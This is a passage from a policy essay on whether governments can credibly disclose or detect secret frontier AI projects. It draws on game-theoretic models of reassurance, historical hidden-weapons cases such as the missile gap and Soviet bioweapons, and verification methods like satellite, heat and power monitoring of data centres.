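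Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly between restraint and acceleration until one of them succeeds. Restraint can then last because each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. A country can carry out this threat only if it notices the acceleration, so a well-hidden project would weaken the threat. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also from RAND, Root similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

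The conditions called Trust and Preemption in the opening section come from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its model has two other outcomes. Under Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe looks so damaging. Under Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. Reassurance can change behaviour only under Trust. Under Safe Harmony, both states would pause without it, and under Preemption, a state would race even if it knew its rival had paused. Under Subversion, the follower races because the leader has paused, so proof of the pause would not restrain it.

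Disclosure could also backfire, because in their model states are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. Figures showing that AI research has doubled in speed might strengthen that confidence, even if they also convinced each government that the other was hiding nothing.

In all of these models, restraint depends on how governments weigh the shared danger against the prize for winning, so the models differ less than their titles suggest. Little is known about how leaders weigh the two. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If Trump rates the prize as highly as his public remarks suggest, showing him that China has no secret project might not persuade him to slow down.

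### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government would deny having a secret project whether or not it had one. Game theorists call such a denial cheap talk, because it carries no expense or risk and doesn't commit the government to anything. A costly signal is an action that does carry a real expense or risk. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that trustworthy states can use costly signals to reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

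The payoffs above show why expense alone does not make a signal credible. Suppose the rival will hold back if it believes the signal and race if it does not. An honest state gains 2 from convincing the rival, because mutual restraint is worth 4 and a mutual race is worth 2. A cheat for which racing alone is worth 5 gains 3. The cheat would accept a larger loss to send the signal than the honest state would, so an expensive joint research institute, for example, might prove very little. A useful signal has to lower the honest state's payoff by less than 2 and the cheat's by more than 3. Giving up advanced chips might meet this test, since a state that intends to hold back needs them less than a state with a hidden data centre to fill.

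Kydd's historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose military concessions at the end of the Cold War would have been much riskier for a Soviet leader who planned to attack. By comparison, publishing the pace of known developers is a weak signal about secret projects, because a state with a secret project can publish true figures for its known companies and lose little.

Some political scientists doubt that states can reassure each other at all, because a prudent government must assume the worst about its rivals. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports laboratory tests of Kydd's theory, which found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is encouraging, although participants in a laboratory risk much less than a government does.

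Rewarding disclosure can make it less informative. *Trust cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* presents a model in which one state reliably responds to cooperation by cooperating. This gives hostile states a strong incentive to cooperate too, so cooperation reveals less about a state's intentions. If the United States promised to relax its chip controls for any country that published how fast its AI developers were progressing, more countries would probably publish, including some with secret projects.

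Cheap talk can reveal a state's intentions. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can back down, fight, build arms or change its alliances. Hostile words can provoke the other state to arm or change its alliances, so a state that uses them anyway reveals something about its intentions. A promise of restraint carries no such risk, so it is harder to believe.

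Markets may be able to make a government's promise to slow AI development more credible. According to *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, leaders can reveal that they mean to cooperate simply by saying so, if businesses make sufficiently costly changes because they expect cooperation. An announced slowdown in AI might lead investors to cancel data centres and chipmakers to cut production, so a government that secretly meant to race would damage the industry it needed by announcing one. A military project that the government paid for directly would be less affected.

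### What silence gives away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can also reveal bad news. Suppose four developers have sped up their research by factors of one, two, three and four. Each wants to look slow, can either prove its figure or say nothing, and knows that everyone else knows it has a figure. The slowest publishes so that nobody suspects it of being faster. The others now average three, so the developer at two publishes as well to look slower. That leaves an average of 3.5, so the developer at three publishes too, and everyone can tell that the silent developer's factor is four. Economists call this unravelling.

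Companies nevertheless keep some bad news to themselves. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its earnings. One reason he gave is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has anything to disclose. Suppose the four speeds are equally common, but half of all developers have never measured theirs. Observers will estimate a silent developer's speed-up at about 2.8, because many silent developers have no figure to publish. Developers at one and two still publish, but those at three and four do better by staying silent.

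A state wondering whether a rival has a secret project is in the same position as Dye's outsiders, because it does not know whether there is anything to reveal. A government without such a project has no document to prove that it has none, and will be as silent on the subject as a government that is hiding one. The rival's silence therefore makes the state neither more nor less suspicious.

Known developers have less excuse for not disclosing their pace. Anthropic has shown that a company can produce an index of how much of its research is led by AI, so observers may wonder why other companies have not published one. If a law required every developer to measure its pace, developers could no longer claim that they lacked a figure. They could still claim that publishing it would help their competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence.

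Unravelling also requires claims that outsiders can verify. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) noted that many economists assume managers' announcements are not credible without costly signals. He assumed the opposite, observing that managers learn about their companies by reading and drafting budgets. Auditors can read budgets too, but a government cannot prove it has no secret project by showing the budgets of the projects it admits to.

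### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A government initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival has a secret project. Given the payoffs in the table above, it will hold back only if that probability falls below one third. The rival then publishes figures on the pace of its known developers. States without a secret project publish such figures 90 percent of the time, and states with one do so 80 percent of the time because they also want to look honest.

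Of 100 hypothetical rivals that look like this one, 40 have secret projects, and 32 of those publish. The other 60 do not, and 54 of those publish. Of the 86 that publish, 32 have secret projects, or about 37 percent. The disclosure has lowered the government's estimate of the chance that its rival has a secret project by only three points, from 40 percent, and the government still races.

Now suppose the government searches instead, using a method that would find half of all secret projects and never raises a false alarm. The search exposes 20 of the 40 rivals with projects, leaving the other 20 and the 60 honest rivals. So if it finds nothing, the government lowers its estimate of the chance that a rival has a secret project to 25 percent, and holds back.

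| What the government has learned | Belief in a secret project |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% |
| The rival published its pace | 37% |
| The rival did not publish | 57% |
| A search found nothing | 25% |
| The rival published and a search found nothing | 23% |

Refusing to publish raises suspicion far more than publishing lowers it. Six honest rivals and eight cheats stay silent, so a silent rival is more likely than not to be a cheat. Silence about the secret project itself is different, because every rival stays silent about that. Once most states publish, an honest state has good reason to publish too, but it should not expect to gain much trust by doing so.

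Publishing again next month would not help much. Three disclosures, each as informative as the first, would lower the estimated probability of a secret project to about 32 percent. But a party that is hiding a project and has published once will probably publish again, so later disclosures are less informative than the first.

The government's starting belief also matters. In this example, a search that would find just over a quarter of secret projects is enough. If the government had started with an 80 percent belief, finding nothing in a search that would detect half of them would lower that belief only to 67 percent.

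### Why a state may prefer to leave its rivals in doubt

An honest government may have reasons to refuse a search. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large, armed power facing a small one that may have acquired weapons of mass destruction. The small power decides whether to invest in weapons, an investment that may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The large power's leader may be a dove who would not attack, a hawk who would attack in any case, or an opportunist who would attack only if he thought the small power was unarmed.

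If the small power always reveals whether it is armed, opportunists will attack it when it is not, so it has a strong reason to arm. If it never reveals this, opportunists may hold back for fear that it is armed, and this "deterrence by doubt" gives it some protection without the expense of weapons. For some values of the costs and risks, ambiguity leaves both powers better off than full inspections would. But the large power gains nothing from ambiguity when weapons are so expensive that the small power would not build them even if everyone knew it was unarmed.

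In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed and unarmed small powers can both prefer silence about whether they have weapons. Under unravelling, an armed one would be expected to show its weapons, since they can deter an attack. But the large power also fears that the small one has a "crazy" leader who might share weapons with terrorists, and it could take the display as a sign of such a leader and attack. Baliga and Sjöström mention Israel's ambiguity about nuclear weapons and Iraq's refusal to remove all doubt about weapons it no longer had.

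The model also gives a state reason to suspect a rival that demands openness. In one outcome, opportunists send a tough message that leads to inspections, because they want to know whether an attack would be safe. Hawks and doves have already decided, and send a conciliatory message. The tough message always increases the risk that the small power will arm.

A country behind in AI could reason in the same way. It might prefer to keep its rival uncertain if proof of weakness would lead the rival to race further ahead or make harsher demands. Qian described an American suspicion that China has a "secret advantage". That suspicion might even suit Beijing if it made Washington more cautious, but it might instead make Washington race harder, and then China would do better to dispel it.

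The comparison with weapons has a limit. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity cannot last if a state gains too much from letting others know what it has. AI companies want customers and investors to know how good their products are, so lasting ambiguity is less likely for them than for a military laboratory that has no products to sell.

A state may also be trying to influence several audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015) considers a country with one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. Any clear answer about the country's strength would encourage one of them to attack. Whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

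### What would make a disclosure more telling

In the worked example, cheats published 80 percent of the time. Had they published less than 67.5 percent of the time, publication would have lowered the government's estimate of the probability of cheating to below one third. A disclosure is therefore more informative when it is riskier or more expensive for a cheat, because cheats will make it less often.

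Outside audits make it more likely that an inaccurate disclosure will be exposed, as when METR found that Anthropic's public report understated the pace of AI development. An auditor with a developer's full chip inventory and computing records might also notice computers whose use nobody could explain. But auditors at Anthropic would learn nothing about a government laboratory elsewhere.

Penalties for lying work better against companies than against governments. Investors can sue a company that misstates its progress, but a government that ordered a project hidden will not punish anyone for hiding it. Other states would have to penalize that government, perhaps by ending chip sales or resuming their own AI work. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state loses some credibility when it breaks a public promise, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to the state's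 survival, and they put more hope in verification.

A rival does not have to take anyone's word for details it can check itself. A government could publish the location, chip count and electricity use of each large data centre, and other states could compare the list with their own satellite images. If a cheating government had to lie about five such details, and each lie had an independent 20 percent chance of exposure, its chance of being caught would be about two in three.

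Independent information may also encourage disclosure. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) modelled companies whose investors have their own information, and found that public information can lead managers to disclose more. Published satellite images might have a similar effect on governments, although governments have no share price to protect.

A list of the chips at declared sites would let a rival estimate how much computing power was unaccounted for. If the rival estimated that a country owned a million H100-equivalents, and the country had declared 900,000, about 100,000 would be left for a secret project, give or take the error in the estimate. Anthropic's September index gives no chip total, so a rival couldn't use it for this calculation.

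## Hidden weapons programmes, feared and real, in earlier rivalries

Governments worried about rivals' secret weapons programmes long before AI. Historians and official inquiries have since established the facts of four cases: the German atomic bomb, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Iraq's weapons. In some, a state raced or went to war over a rival's programme that did not exist or was far smaller than it believed. In others, a programme ran for years while rivals saw little or nothing of it.

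### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. According to HistoryNet, they also began uranium research two years before the Americans and quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for reactors, after Allied raids damaged it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that German physicists knew whatever the Americans knew.

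That same month, German leaders decided against building a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials elsewhere. They kept a small reactor project going. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed, so they missed the American bomb programme at a time when the United States feared a German one that did not exist.

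Neither the German nor the American government disclosed anything about its nuclear programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because it could easily follow the movements of Germany's leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of industrial construction. General Leslie Groves, head of the American Manhattan Project, refused to treat this conclusion as final. In January 1944 he wrote that someone would first have to explain away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

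Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of Allied soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies and seized laboratories, papers and researchers. In November 1944, according to the Nuclear Museum, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, determined that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. He had found papers in Strasbourg, 29 months after the German decision. Years later he called them "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time he still wanted confirmation, and Groves seems to have doubted the finding until the Allies had captured the remaining scientists and equipment in spring 1945.

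By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because Germany was out of the race, and the United States went on to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That is a guess about what Washington would have funded in peacetime, but the case shows that a government can continue a weapons programme after learning that it has no rival.

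Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose, although Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed a few selected members in 1944. Soviet intelligence knew far more, partly from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, took this as a sign of secret work, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, although an American estimate had said it would need about ten years. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the speed to espionage.

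### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that the country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (2011), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, reports that the agency's analysts accepted this as fact. They shouldn't have. In early 1960 American intelligence made the following forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers, which Parkinson and Potter compare with the numbers that later analysis established:

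| Date | Actual number | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts could measure the pace of the Soviet programme fairly well, because American monitors could detect its test flights. In late 1958 a panel of missile experts expected 20 to 30 more flights by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15, so the panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. It still expected a force of up to 400 or 500 missiles, because it assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile it was testing in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had decided, probably in about 1958, to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller model, a decision that the analysts could not detect from their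 accurate count of tests.

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet missile launch areas and confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. The Air Force took the same lack of evidence to mean that American intelligence was missing the sites. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane, which ended American flights over its territory. The next intelligence estimate, in August, contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual military services. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 missiles.

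Within weeks of that estimate, an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, better photographs showed new missile bases under construction. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of the September estimate, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force still believed there were about 50.

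The analysts revised their estimate this sharply even though they claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. A rough calculation shows why partial coverage was enough. If the Soviet Union had built 160 launchers, within the earlier forecast for mid-1961, at eight to a complex, there would have been 20 complexes. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of being in the covered area, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 2 percent. A single hidden complex would have had a 50 percent chance of being missed, so a search like this is much better at ruling out a large programme than a small one.

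The rivalry continued after the mistake was corrected. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, signalled in a speech that Washington knew the missile gap did not exist. *Are you really in a race?* reports that the Soviet side took this as a deliberate humiliation, and suggests that it may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. The Soviet force also grew, and a later estimate in the State Department's records projected 205 to 235 operational launchers by mid-1964. American missile-building may have encouraged this growth, but Penkovsky had already warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and the September 1961 estimate assumed that Soviet leaders had always wanted several hundred.

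The forecasts were only one cause of the scare. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper in the agency's own defence, says they contributed to it but attributes it to the impression made by Soviet missile and space successes in 1957. Khrushchev deliberately strengthened that impression. A state that wants to deter its rival has a reason to make exaggerated claims about its pace, which a frightened rival has little reason to doubt.

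### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and producing such weapons. According to an encyclopaedia article on the *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty has no formal system for checking compliance. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

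*Biohazard*, Alibek's insider memoir of the Soviet biological weapons programme, describes twenty years of expansion that began with the Biological Weapons Convention and made the programme the largest in the world. Its centre was Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. Photographs would not have distinguished these institutes and plants from ordinary laboratories or vaccine factories.

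Outsiders got a clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but they could not work out from one site how large the whole programme was.

That information came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. According to The Guardian (2001), his account led President Bush and the British prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev about the programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992, and that year Russia promised the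 United States and Britain that it would end the programme. The West took 17 years to learn the programme's rough size and 20 to learn most of the details.

The Soviet Union also feared a secret programme that did not exist. *Are you really in a race?* notes that Soviet officials assumed the United States would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, and cheated at least partly in response. The United States had destroyed its stock of biological weapons, the sort of costly signal that Kydd's theory recommends, but this did not convince them. American deception may be one reason. A history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describes a deception campaign that may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some Soviet officials probably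 wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, but the campaign gave them a better argument for building them.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, inspect its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited the facilities Iraq had declared, but Iraq was working on a bomb at other sites. The inspector David Kay told the Senate that the programme involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

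In November 1990, American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb before the late 1990s. Iraq was aiming to have its first weapon in 1991. It would probably have missed that date, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks it could have had a bomb made with Iraqi uranium from late 1992. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated about secret work for years before the Gulf War, but only national intelligence services had any hard information, and they had little.

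Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave inspectors much wider powers. That spring Iraq gave them a reasonably accurate list of the nuclear facilities it had already declared, but left out the sites it had built for the weapons programme. In July, according to the Iraq Inquiry, it sent a letter describing what it called its "peaceful nuclear programme". It did not admit that Al Atheer was a weapons site until October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq released much more information after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen its weapons programmes, left the country.

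The IAEA's original inspection system mostly checked material that states had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. These failures led the agency to introduce the Additional Protocol in May 1997, an extra agreement under which states give inspectors more information and access. States that adopt it also declare certain sites where they keep no nuclear material. Inspectors can now investigate a suspicious place with much less political difficulty, often after a tip from a national intelligence service.

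Baker found no known major failures of the stronger system. That is encouraging, but the count would miss any programme that stayed hidden. The protocol is also voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, so a government with something to hide can refuse to sign, though refusing may raise suspicion.

### Iraq's true denials

In summer 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, and it soon disbanded the programmes. It could not easily prove this because no inspectors had watched. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that honesty was unattractive afterwards because further admissions made other states unlikely to lift sanctions, although continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. According to the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Braut-Hegghammer, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Saddam Hussein ordered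 full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995, but his officials kept acting as if they had something to hide.

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The *Case Study* from the WMD Commission, the official American inquiry, found these assessments "all wrong". It traced the error partly to intelligence agencies' failure to detect Iraq's programme before 1991. After that failure, analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and some read contradictory evidence as a sign of better concealment.

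Most American intelligence agencies thought Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. They matched the size and material of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the explanation a cover story. In the previous section's example, publication lowered a government's suspicion and silence raised it. These analysts were suspicious whatever Iraq said, but under the rules of probability, if a denial makes hidden weapons more likely, the absence of a denial must make them less likely.

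Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that they followed up every lead intelligence services gave them and found nothing. When he told the Security Council in January 2003 that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, Western officials and commentators criticised him. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stocks of biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical ones and no effort to rebuild the nuclear programme. The war killed 4,486 Americans, 318 allied troops and untold thousands of Iraqis, according to *Time*. In a 2006 review that the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, the CIA faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

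Historians disagree about how much the mistake about Iraq's weapons influenced the decision to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides them into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even a fully believable denial from Iraq might not have prevented the war.

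### What openness did in each case

Some of these cases count as both a false alarm and a missed programme, depending on the date or on which government was looking:

| Case | What the suspected state disclosed | What revealed the truth | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| German bomb | Nothing | Captured papers and scientists | 2.5 years |
| Missile gap | Exaggerated claims | Satellites and a spy | 4 years |
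| American biological weapons after 1969 | A true renunciation, alongside secret deception | No single event | Unclear |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | True denials after years of lies | A search after the invasion | 12 years |
| **Missed programmes** | | | |
| Manhattan Project, as Germany saw it | Nothing | The bombing of Hiroshima | 3 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | False denials | Defectors | 17–20 years |
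| Iraq before 1991 | Only its declared sites | Inspections after defeat in war | About 10 years |

A suspected state's own disclosure did not settle the question in any of these cases. Some disclosures did harm. Khrushchev's boasts helped to start an American missile programme larger than his own, and Iraq's partial admissions led analysts to expect more lies. The evidence that changed minds came from people and instruments the suspected government did not control. Even then, persuading people took years, and officials with a stake in the old belief, such as those in the US Air Force, were the last to give it up.

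These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they probably make openness look worse than it is. South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them, and announced this in 1993. Other states largely believed the announcement because South Africa opened its sites and records to the IAEA. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the American national laboratory PNNL, includes that experience among the events that led to the Additional Protocol. Openness has also worked where rivals could check each other from a distance, as with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

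The discovery of a hidden weapons programme in one country can also make another country's denials less believable. According to the Guardian's obituary of Pasechnik, his account of the Soviet programme had an important influence on later assessments of Iraq. The discovery of one secret AI project could similarly lead governments to disbelieve other states' honest denials for years.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

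States ran all of these weapons programmes, whereas private companies do most frontier AI work. Companies leak more than a closed Soviet institute did, because employees change jobs and investors ask questions. But a government may not know what a company has built but not released, so it could deny in good faith that an advanced system exists and be wrong. A secret AI project might also employ far fewer people than the roughly 27,000 in Iraq's nuclear programme, leaving fewer potential defectors.

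Commercial use makes data centres harder to interpret than missile launch pads, which have only one purpose. In this respect AI is more like Biopreparat, with its civilian cover, than like the missile gap, although commentators prefer the comparison with the missile gap. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval summarises a 2026 article in Foreign Policy arguing that Washington is again misjudging its rival, this time by concentrating on how capable models are. On this view, Beijing judges its success by how widely people and companies use AI. If so, each government would learn little about the other's aims from figures on research speed.

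Software is also much easier to copy than a missile. According to Minval, developers downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times after its release in August 2026 and produced about 80 modified versions in just over a month. Nobody can recall those copies. A state that promised to delete a dangerous model would struggle, as Iraq did, to prove that it had kept nothing, and a hidden copy would be far smaller than a stock of chemical shells.

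The comparison works better for the chips that train models. Baker points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Chips don't give off a similar signal, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones, which inspectors could count. He concludes that verifying rules on large-scale training could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, if it first becomes possible to check chips without revealing what runs on them. States would also need to set up a limited inspection system early, because every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

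They would have less time to do this than nuclear negotiators had. American intelligence took about four years to correct its mistaken estimates of a missile gap. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI models can complete has recently been doubling every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in four years.

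## How a secret AI project could be detected

A secret AI project needs chips, a building, electricity, money and people, and each leaves traces that another government can look for. There is no well-known case of one government catching another with a hidden frontier AI project, so the evidence on detection methods comes from data centres whose owners were not hiding them, from other kinds of arms control, and from theory.

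### What the main surveys recommend

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation they need. Five need no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. In arms control, a state's own ways of monitoring others without their consent are called national technical means. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the suspected state's permission. The other two methods depend on chipmakers building chips that report their own location or forbidden uses.

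Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), start from what governments would want to check. The first goal is to locate AI chips. The other two are to confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run and that a model's test results are authentic. They think verification is feasible with enough political will, but that most of the mechanisms they list need years of research first.

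*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to expose a violation on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites are only supplements in this scheme, because a determined state could evade them even if they were done well.

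The most recent survey, by Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five to the use of declared chips, and three to stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. The remaining eight concern covert projects. In order of priority, they are:

1. whistleblowers
2. intelligence on known high-risk targets
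3. intelligence to find unknown targets
4. interviews
5. international search warrants
6. public orders from leaders to comply
7. polygraphs
8. sting operations

The ranking is an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all.

Both of the later surveys thus rely more on people than on satellites, while other proposals often rely more on satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included satellite surveillance. Only two, both from MIRI, included tracking where AI researchers work, and two had no method for finding hidden computing.

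### Images, heat and exhaust

Large data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) searched images for large uniform buildings, several structures of similar size, and visible electrical equipment. It started from a list of addresses, which a government looking for a secret site would not have, and still warned that some addresses could be out of date and that new sites might not appear in the images yet.

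According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. The main clue is the cooling equipment. They also report that Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. However, nobody had tried to hide the sites it was looking for, and secret ones may be harder to find.

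Outsiders have also mapped China's AI data centres, in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American nonprofit SCSP. A map like this helps detect secret projects mainly by narrowing the search to sites that are not on it.

Exhaust from gas turbines can reveal an AI data centre. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument, to measure pollution from the power plant that supplies Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. The site had about 770,000 chips and drew nearly a gigawatt. Emissions rose as the plant expanded, reaching levels far higher than its permit implied. However, the researchers knew where to look, and the method would not detect a site powered by nuclear or hydroelectric energy.

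Heat is harder to avoid, since almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Wasil and colleagues therefore think infrared images are particularly promising, but a state could put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in calm, shallow water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but the source of the noise would be hard to identify. The best chance of detection would come during construction, because building capsules to house the cluster takes the same skills as building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and only 20 to 30 ships may be able to lay the power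 cables.

Repairs would be the biggest problem for a secret project on the seabed. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work was interrupted about every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and nobody could reach the seabed to reseat a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to hide a site underground or disguise it as another kind of industry than to put it underwater.

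### Electricity

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, including power for its other equipment. A government that obtained a rival's grid data, probably by espionage, could look for consumption on this scale that no declared factory or town explained. The rival could respond by building the data centre inside a power plant, so the electricity never reached the grid. Small sites might not need to hide their consumption, since 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, according to Scher and Thiergart.

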